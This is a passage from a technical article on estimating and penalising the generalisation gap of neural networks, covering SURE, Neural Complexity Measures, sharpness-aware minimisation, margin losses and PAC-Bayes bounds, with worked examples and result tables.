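Training would choose C, which has the highest true loss. Adding a thousand networks whose gaps were predicted accurately would raise the predictor's R squared but would not change this choice. If the predicted gap for C were 2.00, the error would be larger but harmless, since training would choose B. Adding the same constant to every prediction would also do no harm.

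Streeter turns this into a formula. Let $R$ be the penalty and $\hat f$ the network that minimises $L_S + R$. For any network $f$, the slack $\Delta(f)$ is the amount by which $L_S(f) + R(f)$ overestimates the true loss, and $U(f)$ is the amount by which $L_S(f) + R(f)$ exceeds its minimum. If $f^*$ has the lowest true loss, then

$$L_D(\hat f) - L_D(f^*) = \max_f \,\big[\Delta(f) - \Delta(\hat f) - U(f)\big]$$

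In the example, $\hat f$ is C, with a slack of −0.55. B has a slack of 0 and lies 0.15 above the minimum, so the loss from choosing C is 0 + 0.55 − 0.15 = 0.40. Streeter concludes that a good regulariser is an upper bound on the gap that is tight for networks close to the best one. The bound can be far too high for all the others.

Ordinary penalties are, to some extent, estimates of the gap. Streeter retrained the last layer of a digit classifier with four regularisers and scaled each into an upper bound on the validation loss. The bound from a penalty on squared weights was up to 1.70 too high, while the bound from label smoothing, which trains on slightly less certain labels, was never more than 0.18 too high. Yet the weight penalty's bound was more accurate near the best networks, and the penalty gave a lower test loss (0.0233 against 0.0254). These bounds relied on a validation set.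 Streeter left open whether the margin-based predictions of Jiang and colleagues could also improve regularisation.

### Optimism in linear regression

In classical regression, statisticians can calculate the expected gap without held-out data. Suppose the inputs are fixed and each outcome $y_i$ is an unknown mean plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. A model fitted to these outcomes has the fitted values $\hat y_i$. To test it, one draws fresh outcomes $\tilde y_i$ at the same inputs, with the same means but new noise. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (2017) gives the expected difference between the two errors, known as the optimism:

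$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (\tilde y_i - \hat y_i)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i - \hat y_i)^2\right] = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{Cov}(y_i, \hat y_i)$$

The covariance comes from expanding the squares. Old and fresh outcomes have the same mean and variance, so all terms cancel except the products of outcome and fitted value. The fitted value depends on the old outcome, because the model was fitted to it, but is independent of the fresh one. The more closely a model follows the noise in its training outcomes, the larger the covariance and the gap.

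Tibshirani and Rosset's *Excess Optimism* (2016) divides the sum of the covariances by $\sigma^2$ to get the model's degrees of freedom. For ordinary linear regression, the degrees of freedom equal the number of parameters $p$, so the expected gap is $2\sigma^2 p/n$.

With 100 points, 20 parameters and a noise variance of 1, the expected training error is 1 − 20/100 = 0.8 if the model has the right form, because the 20 parameters fit a fifth of the noise variance. On fresh outcomes, the noise contributes 1 and errors in the estimated parameters add 0.2, so the expected error is 1.2. The gap is 0.4, which matches the formula.

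This penalty is the same for all values of the 20 parameters, so adding it to the training error doesn't change the fit, but it is useful for choosing between models. A model with 30 parameters has an expected gap of 0.6, so it is the better choice only if it lowers the training error by more than 0.2.

### Stein's unbiased risk estimate

The covariances are harder to calculate for more complicated models. In 1981, the statistician Charles Stein showed that one can replace them with derivatives if the noise is normally distributed and the fitted values change smoothly enough with the outcomes:

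$$\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{Cov}(y_i, \hat y_i) = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\partial \hat y_i}{\partial y_i}\right]$$

If raising one outcome by 0.1 raises the fitted value at that point by 0.02, the derivative is 0.2. In the regression example, the 100 derivatives average 0.2 and add up to 20, the number of parameters.

Adding $2\sigma^2/n$ times the sum of the derivatives to the training error gives Stein's unbiased risk estimate, or SURE. On average, SURE equals the error on fresh outcomes for any fitting method chosen in advance. Picking the method with the lowest SURE makes the estimate too optimistic.

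Deep image classifiers do not meet these conditions. Their labels are classes, not numbers with Gaussian noise of known variance, and people usually judge them by their error rate. NTNU's course page *MA8701 Advanced methods in statistical inference and learning* notes that versions of the optimism formula hold approximately for cross-entropy but not in general for the error rate. Computing the derivatives would also require knowing how a small change in each label affects the whole training run.

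Another problem is that classifiers are applied to new images, rather than to the training images with fresh labels. The difference matters even in the regression example, where the expected error rises from 1.2 to about 1.25 if the 20 input variables are normally distributed and the test examples have new inputs.

The difference matters much more for models that fit their training data exactly. Their fitted values equal the training outcomes, so every derivative is 1 and the expected gap at the same inputs is $2\sigma^2$, whatever the model does elsewhere. The formula therefore cannot distinguish between such models. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024) extends degrees of freedom to new inputs. It defines a model's degrees of freedom as the number of features with which least squares regression would have the same optimism.

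### Denoising without clean images

Image denoising meets Stein's conditions much better. A sensor records a noisy image $y$, which is the clean image $x$ plus noise, and a network $f$ tries to recover $x$. Training normally minimises the squared difference between $f(y)$ and $x$, which requires clean images. In medical imaging, these may require a higher dose of X-rays. For an image with $K$ pixels and Gaussian noise of known variance, SURE estimates the same error from the noisy image alone:

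$$\frac{1}{K}\lVert y - f(y) \rVert^2 - \sigma^2 + \frac{2\sigma^2}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{\partial f_i(y)}{\partial y_i}$$

Here $f_i(y)$ is the $i$-th pixel of the network's output. The derivatives penalise the network for copying noise. A network could reduce the first term to zero by returning the noisy image unchanged, but every derivative would then be 1 and the estimate would be 0 − σ² + 2σ² = σ². This is the correct error, because all the noise is still in the image.

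They are also much easier to compute than for a classifier, because they describe how the network's output responds to its input, not how training responds to a label. *Training and Refining Deep Learning Based Denoisers without Ground Truth Data* (Soltanayev and Chun, 2018) estimates their sum by adding a tiny amount of random noise to the image and measuring how far the output moves in the direction of the noise. This takes one extra pass through the network. In the paper's main experiment, it increased training time from about 7 hours to 11.

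The table shows their results on 68 test photographs, in decibels. An increase of three decibels corresponds to roughly half the squared error. BM3D is a conventional denoising algorithm that requires no training.

| Noise level ($\sigma$) | BM3D | Network trained with SURE | Network trained on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 28.56 | 28.97 | 29.20 |
| 50 | 25.62 | 25.93 | 26.22 |
| 75 | 24.20 | 24.31 | 24.66 |

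Training without clean images increased the squared error by only 5% to 8%. Soltanayev and Chun also trained a small network on handwritten digits without the derivative term. At a noise level of 50, it reached 19.85 decibels, even though they stopped training early to limit overfitting. Adding the derivative term raised this to 25.23 decibels, almost matching the 25.24 reached by training with clean images.

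SURE needs no clean version of an image, so one can also use it to adjust a trained network to the image being denoised. On nine colour images with a noise level of 25, this raised the average from 31.19 to 31.95 decibels, compared with 31.47 for a network trained on clean images.

In *Unsupervised Learning with Stein's Unbiased Risk Estimator* (2018), Metzler, Mousavi and colleagues trained convolutional networks in the same way for denoising and other image recovery tasks. Researchers still use the method. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (2025) reports that a denoiser trained with Stein's estimator (SURE) gave similar results to one trained on clean images.

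SURE has versions for other kinds of noise, such as the random variation in photon counts, but the noise distribution must be known exactly (Tachella and Davies, 2026, *Self-Supervised Learning from Noisy and Incomplete Data*). In *UNSURE* (Tachella, Davies and Jacques, 2024), SURE with the correct noise statistics nearly matched training on clean images, reaching 29.77 decibels on photographs compared with 29.91. But in a magnetic resonance imaging experiment, assuming a noise level of 0.05 when the true level was 0.03 gave only 28.05 decibels, compared with 36.63 for training on clean images. Assuming no noise at all gave a better result, 34.32 decibels.

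Their own method doesn't need the noise level. It restricts the network so that the derivatives average zero, which removes the unknown variance from the formula. It reached 35.73 decibels in the same experiment.

In denoising, SURE estimates the difference between a network's error measured against noisy images and its error measured against clean versions of the same images. This is narrower in scope than the generalisation gap, because a denoiser can still do worse on new images than on those it was trained on. SURE therefore removes the need for clean images, but measuring performance on new images still requires a held-out set.

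### Learning the gap from many tasks

When the noise distribution is unknown, one can try to learn the gap from examples. In *Neural Complexity Measures*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2020) train one network to predict the generalisation gaps of others and use its output as a penalty in their training loss. They call the predicting network Neural Complexity and the others learners.

The predictor receives a batch of training inputs with their labels, a batch of held-out inputs without labels, and the learner's outputs for both. It doesn't use the learner's weights, so rescaling them without changing the outputs doesn't affect the prediction, and the same predictor can work with learners of different sizes.

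An encoder turns each input into a list of numbers. An attention layer then compares every held-out input with all the training inputs and gives more weight to the similar ones. For example, if a held-out input is 2.1 and the training inputs are 2.0 and −4.0, most of the weight might go to 2.0. The layer uses these weights to average the predictor's information about the training examples, including their labels. A few more layers turn the result for each held-out input into a single number, and the average of these numbers is the predicted gap. The order of the examples doesn't affect the predicted gap.

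For classification, the predictor also uses the learner's training loss, and an extra layer multiplies each image's encoding by its label. This layer was essential in a test on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, in which learners saw one example of each of ten characters. Learners reached 92.93% accuracy with the full predictor. Accuracy fell to 72.09% when Lee and colleagues removed several other components one after another, and to 23.69% when they also removed the multiplying layer.

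The learner minimises

$$L_{\text{reg}}(f) = L_S(f) + \lambda\, \mathrm{NC}\big(X_{\text{tr}}, Y_{\text{tr}}, X_{\text{new}}, f(X_{\text{tr}}), f(X_{\text{new}})\big)$$

where $X_{\text{tr}}$ and $Y_{\text{tr}}$ are the training inputs and labels, and $X_{\text{new}}$ are the held-out inputs. Since the predictor is itself a neural network, gradients can pass through it to the learner's answers and from there to the learner's weights. The penalty can therefore change how the learner answers the held-out inputs, although it has no labels for them.

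### Training the predictor and the learners in turn

An untrained predictor gives useless penalties, so the penalty's weight $\lambda$ starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1 as the predictor improves. Each learner trains on a task with the current penalty. Lee and colleagues then measure the learner's true gap using held-out labels, and save the gap with the inputs and answers in a memory bank. The predictor trains on random batches from this bank, and the next learners use the improved predictor.

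The memory bank makes this computationally feasible because the predictor can reuse each training run many times. It also keeps examples from earlier learners, which trained with weaker penalties or none. The predictor's loss function is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so a few learners with very large gaps cannot dominate its training.

Someone with only one dataset can create tasks by splitting it repeatedly. For each task in the image experiments, Lee and colleagues drew 40,000 training and 10,000 validation examples from the original training set. They then used the resulting predictor to regularise a learner on the full training set.

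### Results on sine curves

In the first experiment, small networks trained for 16 steps to learn a sine curve from ten points. Each task's curve had a random height and horizontal shift. Across many batches, the predicted gaps had an R squared of 0.9589 with the true gaps. The table shows the mean squared error on new points after different numbers of steps. The results for weight penalties and dropout use the settings that had the lowest error at 16 steps. MetaReg is an earlier method that learns from many tasks how strongly to penalise each weight.

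| Regulariser | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.17 | 4.04 | 4.05 | 4.04 | 4.05 |
| Squared-weight penalty | 4.08 | 3.98 | 3.94 | 3.96 | 4.00 |
| MetaReg | 4.04 | 3.93 | 3.89 | 3.90 | 4.00 |
| Dropout | 4.10 | 4.00 | 3.96 | 3.98 | 4.02 |
| Neural Complexity | 3.87 | 3.60 | 3.36 | 3.13 | 2.93 |

Neural Complexity clearly did best, but the other learners had learned very little. Over the stated range of amplitudes, predicting zero for every point gives an average squared error of about 4.25, so 4.05 is barely an improvement. Lee and colleagues attribute the large advantage to how quickly learners overfit ten points. A simpler explanation is that the predictor had been trained on many sine curves and could give the learner information about their shape, which a standard weight penalty cannot do.

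In another test that supports this, they applied the predictor to a nearest-neighbour method, which gives each new point the value of the closest training point. The method fitted the training data perfectly, but the predictor gave it a high penalty because the method's curve was not shaped like a sine wave.

Lee and colleagues also tested the predictor on learners unlike those it had trained on, changing their activation function, learning rate, width and depth. Its predictions stayed accurate except for much wider or deeper networks. The penalty still lowered the test loss in most cases, but not for networks with four layers.

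### Results on images

Lee and colleagues then compared regularisers on five image datasets. One of these regularisers, mixup, trains the network on blends of two images and their labels. The table gives average test accuracy over five runs.

| Regulariser | Digits (MNIST) | Clothes (Fashion-MNIST) | Japanese characters (KMNIST) | House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.31% | 88.21% | 91.12% | 93.23% | 79.76% |
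| Squared-weight penalty | 98.36% | 88.46% | 91.31% | 94.06% | 79.84% |
| Label smoothing | 98.57% | 89.15% | 91.40% | 94.70% | 80.45% |
| Mixup | 97.80% | 89.50% | 91.10% | 94.88% | 80.92% |
| Neural Complexity | 99.03% | 89.74% | 96.30% | 93.83% | 81.15% |

Neural Complexity had the highest average on four datasets, but its lead over mixup on clothes and CIFAR-10 is within measurement uncertainty. On house numbers, all three ordinary regularisers had higher averages. The paper does not report combining Neural Complexity with any of them.

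The gain of about 5 points on Japanese characters is by far the largest. On this dataset, as on the digits and clothes datasets, the learner had only one hidden layer, but the predictor encoded the images with a four-layer convolutional network, a type better suited to images. The learner may have benefited from what this stronger network had learned about the characters. On house numbers and CIFAR-10, the learner and the encoder were both ResNet-18 networks, and the gains over no regulariser were only 0.6 and 1.4 points.

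Lee and colleagues checked whether the extra capacity alone could explain those two smaller gains. Learners with four times the capacity reached 93.88% on house numbers, about the same as with Neural Complexity, but only 80.47% on CIFAR-10. Lee and colleagues did not report this comparison for the Japanese characters.

The CIFAR-10 accuracies are low for all the regularisers, partly because the researchers used a fixed learning rate and no data augmentation. In the random-label experiments of 2016, an Inception network trained on the true labels without the usual regularisers reached 85.75% accuracy. It is therefore unclear how much the penalty would improve a well-tuned training procedure.

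### What the predictor needs to know

A predictor that was accurate for every possible learner would have to be a good classifier itself. Suppose a learner changes only its answer for one held-out image, from 3 to 8. The true loss falls if the image shows an 8 and rises if it shows a 3. The predictor doesn't receive the label, so to predict the change in the gap correctly, it has to work out from the image which digit is more likely.

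The learned penalty can therefore contain detailed information about the task, unlike a penalty on the size of the weights. This explains how it could improve on regularisers that contain no information about digits or sine curves. But as one of the paper's reviewers pointed out, a predictor for CIFAR-10 would probably be of little use for house numbers without retraining.

How the predictor is trained affects how much data the method saves. Like the margin regressions, the predictor needs held-out labels for its own training, though not for the network whose gap it predicts. With a single dataset, repeated splitting provides these labels and still lets the final learner train on all the data, but it requires many extra training runs.

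Using the predictor also requires unlabelled held-out inputs. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that later versions could work with training data alone. Such a version might work less well, because the penalty could no longer directly correct the learner's answers to held-out inputs.

### Test loss below training loss

Lee and colleagues found that, in all their experiments, learners regularised by Neural Complexity had a lower loss on test data than on training data. They take this as evidence that the predictor is precise enough for learners to push the true gap below zero.

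A perfect estimate of the gap would not normally have this effect. It would lead training to the network with the lowest true loss, and that network should do about equally well on the training set and on new data. Its gap might be slightly negative for one training set and slightly positive for another.

The negative gaps may instead come from the way the method uses held-out inputs. If $\lambda$ is 1 and the predictor gives the exact gap on a set of held-out examples, the objective becomes

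$$L_S(f) + \big(L_{\text{new}}(f) - L_S(f)\big) = L_{\text{new}}(f)$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on those examples. The training loss cancels out, and the learner minimises only its loss on the held-out examples. If the reported test loss comes from the same examples, one would expect it to be lower than the training loss, just as training loss is normally lower than test loss. A lower test loss is still an achievement, because the learner never receives the labels. But one would need a further set of examples, not used for the penalty, to find out how well it does on entirely new data.

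For long training runs on images, Lee and colleagues also had to limit the penalty. They treated any predicted gap below −0.1 as −0.1, so that lowering it further did not reduce the training loss. They describe this limit as critical for performance, because without it the predictor was overconfident about how well the learners generalised.

### Correlation and cause

A measure can correlate with the gap without being a useful penalty, because reducing the measure may not reduce the gap. Lee and colleagues argue that their method avoids this problem. After learners train with the penalty, the predictor receives their true gaps, so it keeps getting feedback on whether its predictions caused the learners to generalise.

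This feedback is an advantage over a regression fitted once to a fixed pool of networks. If training lowers the learners' predicted gap without lowering the true one, their results go into the memory bank and can correct the predictor's error. However, the predictor still learns only which answers go with which gaps, and never compares two copies of the same learner trained with and without the penalty.

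Comparisons of test loss and accuracy with and without the penalty show that adding it improved the results, but they don't show which property of the learners was responsible. The feedback also corrects the predictor only while it is still training, so if a learner on a new task exploits an error in the finished predictor, nothing corrects that error.

The probabilistic bound that Lee and colleagues derive has a similar limit. It uses the predictor's errors on a sample of networks to bound how often errors of a given size will occur on other networks from the same source. If 30 out of 1,000 predictions were off by more than 0.1, the bound would give 95% confidence that at least 88% of predictions for further networks would be within 0.1. Networks trained to minimise the predicted gap come from a different source, so the bound does not cover them unless the sample already consists of such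 networks.

### Objections from reviewers

The published NeurIPS reviews of *Neural Complexity Measures* (2020) were mostly positive about the idea but raised several practical objections. One reviewer asked how the researchers could know the true loss, which is needed to train the predictor. The researchers estimate it from labelled held-out examples.

Several reviewers worried that processing whole datasets at every step would take too much computation. One of them also objected that cross-validation would give a more precise estimate of the gap on a single dataset, probably in less time. Lee and colleagues replied that the predictor uses small batches, and this reviewer accepted their answers. The published paper still doesn't compare the method's total computing time with that of cross-validation or ordinary tuning.

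The same reviewer asked how the method would distinguish networks that all fit their training data almost perfectly but generalise differently, and considered the question unresolved after the reply. Other gap predictors are most often tested on such networks. The reviewer suggested testing the method on the networks from the 2020 competition, but the paper does not include this test.

Another reviewer asked whether learners might overfit the validation inputs used for the penalty, and later noted that the question had not been answered. Reviewers also complained about missing details, such as the number of tasks and splits, and two of the five judged that the work could not be reproduced from the paper. One wanted a comparison with MetaReg on images, which would have been a stronger test than a comparison on sine curves.

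### Few successors

Neural Complexity seems to have had few, if any, direct successors up to 2026. Lee and colleagues planned to remove the need for held-out inputs and to try the method on ImageNet, but no well-known later system appears to train a general gap predictor and use it as a penalty. The method is hard to use in practice because the predictor has to learn each new kind of task from many training runs. Label smoothing and mixup work immediately, and they did better than Neural Complexity on house numbers.

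## Training on sharpness, margins and generalisation bounds

Researchers more often build a hand-designed measure into the training objective than learn a gap predictor and use it as a penalty. The measure is usually sharpness, a margin or a bound on the true loss. It can improve training even if it predicts the generalisation gap poorly.

### Explaining and regularising

*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* separates the question of whether lower values of a measure go with better generalisation across many trained networks from the question of whether penalising that measure during training improves a network in a particular setting. Weight decay, for example, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, often improves accuracy on new data, but the weight norm had an average rank correlation of only 0.05 with the generalisation gap in the large 2019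 comparison of measures.

Rescaling accounts for part of this difference. In a trained ReLU network, successive weights of 10 and 0.1 have the same effect as two weights of 1 but a much larger norm. But during training, the penalty pushes both weights towards 1, because this lowers the sum of squares without changing the network's outputs. According to the paper, this may be one reason why the weight norm did predict the gap well in some of its collections of networks trained with weight decay.

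According to the paper, a measure that explains generalisation across many networks should be a promising penalty, but a penalty that improves generalisation may not explain it across many networks. The success of a penalty on sharpness is therefore only weak evidence that flat networks generalise better.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

The best-known penalty on sharpness comes from Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) replaces the training loss at the current weights $w$ with the highest training loss within a distance $\rho$ of them:

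$$\min_w \; \max_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert_2 \le \rho} L_S(w + \epsilon) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_2^2$$

The first term is the training loss plus the worst-case sharpness, and the second is ordinary weight decay.

Searching the whole ball for its highest point at every training step would take too long, so SAM makes a single guess. It computes the gradient $g$ of the loss on a batch of examples. Close to $w$, the loss rises fastest in the direction of $g$, so SAM takes one step of length $\rho$ that way:

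$$\hat\epsilon = \rho\, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2}$$

It then computes the gradient again at $w + \hat\epsilon$, returns to $w$ and uses this second gradient for the update:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \nabla L_S(w + \hat\epsilon)$$

A small example shows why this leads to flatter regions. Suppose the loss for two weights, $x$ and $y$, is $\tfrac{1}{2}y^2(1 + x^2)$. The minima form a valley floor along $y = 0$, and the valley is flattest at $x = 0$. At $x = 2$ and $y = 0.1$, the ordinary gradient is 0.02 in $x$ and 0.5 in $y$. With $\rho = 0.1$, SAM moves to about $y = 0.2$, where the gradient is 0.08 in $x$ and 1.0 in $y$. This quadruples the gradient component that moves $x$ towards the flatter part of the valley, but only doubles the one that moves $y$ towards the floor.

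$\hat\epsilon$ also depends on $w$, so the exact gradient includes a term with second derivatives. Foret and colleagues drop this term to save time. When they included it in a first experiment, the results were unexpectedly worse.

Each update needs two gradient computations instead of one, so SAM roughly doubles the cost of training.

### Gains from SAM

SAM set several accuracy records in 2020. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the test error of one large network from 19.7% to 14.6% with basic data augmentation. With a stronger regulariser and better augmentation, it reduced the error of the same type of network only from 10.6% to 10.3%. For a fair comparison, the networks without SAM could train for twice as many epochs if that helped.

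Their ImageNet results also allow a comparison of training runs that used about the same amount of compute. The table gives test errors for residual networks of three depths.

| Network | SAM, 100 epochs | Ordinary, 200 epochs | SAM, 200 epochs | Ordinary, 400 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22.5% | 22.3% | 21.4% | 22.3% |
| ResNet-101 | 20.2% | 20.9% | 19.4% | 22.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 19.2% | 20.3% | 18.5% | 20.9% |

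Spending the extra computation on ordinary training worked slightly better than SAM for the smallest network on the shorter schedule. SAM did better in the other five comparisons, partly because the two larger networks overfitted during 400 epochs of ordinary training.

The largest gains came when many training labels were wrong. When 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels were random, a residual network reached 26.2% accuracy on correctly labelled test images with ordinary training, 70.2% with mixup and 77.9% with SAM.

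SAM still needs held-out data. For the CIFAR experiments, Foret and colleagues set aside 10% of the training images to choose $\rho$, although they found that 0.05 was a good default.

A 2022 study found SAM particularly helpful for vision transformers on ImageNet, where ordinary training tends to end in very sharp minima. *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) proposes a more faithful implementation of the method. It cites versions for datasets with very uneven class sizes, versions that reduce computation by using SAM for only some updates, and a 2025 paper on how SAM selects flatter minima late in training. If SAM's benefit mostly arises late, developers could avoid much of its extra computation by training normally at first.

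### Whether lower sharpness explains the gains

SAM finds flatter networks than ordinary training. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, Foret and colleagues measured a largest Hessian eigenvalue of about 24 with ordinary training and 1.0 with SAM.

But one of their own results does not fit the theory behind the method. The theory bounds the true loss using the sharpness of the loss over the whole training set, while in practice each processor looks for the worst perturbation for its own small share of a batch. The bound does not explain why smaller shares tended to give better test accuracy, or why sharpness measured on small groups of examples also predicted the gap better in the two downloadable tasks of the 2020 competition.

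Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, tested the explanation on a problem simple enough to analyse fully. Each input is a list of 30 numbers, all 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of the first two. They trained networks with one hidden layer on 100 examples and measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature in all directions. For a network that fits its training data exactly under squared loss, this equals

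$$\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \nabla_w f(x_i) \rVert^2$$

Sharpness depends only on how strongly a network's outputs on the training inputs change with its weights, so a network can be very flat and still give wrong answers on all other inputs.

Whether the flattest networks generalise well depends on small details of the architecture. Wen and colleagues prove that they do if the hidden units have no bias terms and there are enough training examples. With bias terms, one of the flattest networks memorises the data. It has a separate hidden unit for each training example and outputs 0 for every other input, so it gets all new inputs wrong. Another network solves the problem perfectly with four hidden units. Both have the lowest possible sharpness, about 22.3 for this problem, so sharpness cannot be used to distinguish them.

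They then trained such networks with SAM, using one example at a time, because earlier theory links this version to a low trace.

| Architecture | Do all the flattest networks generalise? | Did SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias terms | yes | yes |
| Bias terms | no | no |
| Bias terms and simplified batch normalisation | yes | yes |
| Bias terms and simplified layer normalisation | no | yes |

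In the second row, SAM reached a flatter network than gradient descent with weight decay did, but that network generalised much worse. In the last row, flat networks that memorise the training data also exist, yet SAM found a flat network that generalised almost perfectly. Something other than low sharpness must have led SAM to it, and Wen and colleagues do not know what.

These experiments do not show that sharpness is irrelevant. SAM may help by leading training to a flat region, where another property of the training process determines which flat network it finds. The networks were tiny, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only a few architectures.

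### Sharpness in larger networks

In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) studied networks closer to those used in practice. They measured sharpness with perturbations proportional to the size of each weight, so that rescaling the layers does not affect the result.

Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, one version of the sharpness measure had almost no correlation with test error. With another version, the flattest networks tended to have the highest error. Among 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds, the correlation between sharpness and error did not exceed 0.04 on any test set, even though the copies' error rates ranged from 45% to 95% on one set of unusual sentences.

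A third group consisted of 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. Nearly all had been fine-tuned on ImageNet, with different settings. Flatter versions did consistently worse on drawings and other images unlike ordinary photographs, probably because of the learning rate. High learning rates tend to lead to flatter networks, but they also change more of what the model learned in pretraining, and that pretraining had made it robust to unusual images.

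To check whether large datasets or incomplete training caused these failures, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 residual networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, some of them with SAM, and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among residual networks with the same data augmentation and mixup settings, flatter networks had lower test error. Across all settings, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 for one version of the sharpness measure and −0.36 for another. The transformers showed no strong positive correlation, even within groups that shared the same settings.

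The best definition of sharpness also depends on the data. The researchers show this with a simple network that multiplies pairs of weights to get the coefficients of a linear regression. With a suitable scaling, its average-case sharpness is the sum of the absolute coefficients, and its worst-case sharpness is the largest of them. Coefficients of (2, 0, 0, 0) give 2 by both definitions, while (1, 1, 1, 1) gives an average-case sharpness of 4 and a worst-case sharpness of 1. Average-case sharpness is therefore lower for the first set, which is appropriate if only a few inputs matter, and worst-case sharpness is lower for the second, which is appropriate if they all do.

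This evidence does not rule out lower sharpness as the cause of SAM's gains, for two reasons. First, comparing finished networks does not test what happens when training reduces sharpness and everything else stays the same. SAM can lower each network's error even if differences in augmentation or learning rate hide the effect across a collection of networks. Second, sharpness may need to be combined with another measure. In the 2026 study of sharpness and complexity, combining larger perturbations with a measure of complexity gave few contradictions for vision transformers. Neither reason shows that lower sharpness causes SAM's gains.

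### Losses that enlarge margins

Margins became a training objective before they became a gap predictor. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, introduced the approximate distance to the decision boundary that the margin predictor later used. They chose a target distance $\gamma_l$ for each of several layers and penalised every training example that fell short of it. For an example with correct class $y$ and another class $i$, the penalty at layer $l$ is

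$$\max\left\{0,\; \gamma_l + \frac{f_i(x) - f_y(x)}{\lVert \nabla_{x^l} f_i(x) - \nabla_{x^l} f_y(x) \rVert}\right\}$$

The fraction is the example's distance to the boundary, negative if the example is correctly classified and positive if it is misclassified. With a target distance of 3, a correctly classified example 2 units from the boundary gets a penalty of 1, one 4 units away gets none, and a misclassified example 2 units away gets 5. The full loss combines the penalties for the other classes, sums the results over layers and examples, and adds a small cross-entropy term to speed up training.

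The denominator is a gradient, so minimising the loss exactly would require second derivatives. Elsayed and colleagues treat the denominator as a constant during each update and recalculate it for the next one. On MNIST, this made little difference to accuracy and saved a lot of memory. Training still took 20% to 60% longer than with cross-entropy alone.

With all the training data and correct labels, the margin loss did no better than cross-entropy. Both reached 99.4% on MNIST, about 90% on CIFAR-10 and 78% on ImageNet. The margin loss helped when training data were scarce or mislabelled. With only 68 training digits, the best margin network was about 3.7 points more accurate than one trained with cross-entropy. With 1% or 5% of CIFAR-10, the advantage was 2.5 points. When 80% of the MNIST labels were wrong, the margin loss raised accuracy from 93.9% to 96.4%.

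The networks were also more accurate on images with small changes designed to cause errors. The ImageNet network classified 44% of these images correctly, compared with 33% for a network trained with cross-entropy. Larger margins lead to this robustness more directly than to better generalisation, because an image further from the decision boundary has to change more before the network classifies it differently.

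No single distance measure was best in every experiment. The one that did best when trained on 68 digits did slightly worse than cross-entropy when the MNIST labels were wrong. Elsayed and colleagues used validation data to choose the target distances and other settings.

Three of the researchers who developed this loss also worked on the margin predictor of Jiang and colleagues, published later in 2018. That paper tested the margin loss as a predictor of the gap and found that it performed poorly. The loss had an adjusted R squared, which corrects for the number of inputs, of 0.35, 0.68 and 0.74 in the three pools of networks, compared with 0.94, 0.87 and 0.97 for the full set of normalised margin statistics. On networks left out of the fit, its R squared was negative in all three pools. The margin loss is therefore another penalty that can help training without explaining the differences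 between trained networks.

Jiang and colleagues hoped that their more accurate predictor would lead to better loss functions, but left the question open. Their formula is not an obvious choice of penalty because some of its coefficients have opposite signs. Minimising it would enlarge some margins and shrink others, in proportions fitted to one pool of networks. The margin loss predicts the gap much less accurately, but minimising it always pushes training examples away from the boundary.

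### Training on a PAC-Bayes bound

SAM's objective comes from an upper bound on the true loss, but it is not itself a bound, because Foret and colleagues replaced one of the bound's terms with weight decay, whose strength can be chosen freely. One can also minimise a complete bound, so that the objective's final value is an upper bound on the network's true loss.

PAC-Bayes bounds are suited to use as training objectives because they can be differentiated. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, optimised such a bound directly and obtained informative guarantees for networks with millions of weights and only tens of thousands of training examples. Many other bounds guarantee nothing in this setting.

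Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues developed the method further in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (2020). Each weight has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ instead of a single value, and these define the distribution $Q$ in the bound. Every training step draws random noise $v$, sets the weight to $\mu + \sigma v$, and computes the gradient of the bound with respect to $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Less noise lowers the average training loss but, with a broad prior $P$, raises the divergence, so weights keep a large $\sigma$ only where noise barely raises the loss.

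The form of the bound matters. If $B = \big(\mathrm{KL}(Q \Vert P) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)\big)/2n$ and $L_S(Q)$ is the average training loss under the noise, the standard bound is $L_S(Q) + \sqrt{B}$. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also use

$$L_D(Q) \;\le\; \left(\sqrt{L_S(Q) + B} + \sqrt{B}\right)^2$$

With 50,000 examples and a divergence of about 490, $B$ is 0.005. For a training loss of 0.02, the standard bound is 0.091 and the new one is 0.052. For a training loss of 0.4, the bounds are 0.471 and 0.500. The new bound is therefore tighter for tasks that the network can learn well.

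Both bounds require a loss between 0 and 1, but cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the researchers cap and rescale it for training. After training, they compute a separate bound on the error rate, which they call a risk certificate.

### Why the bound still holds after training minimises it

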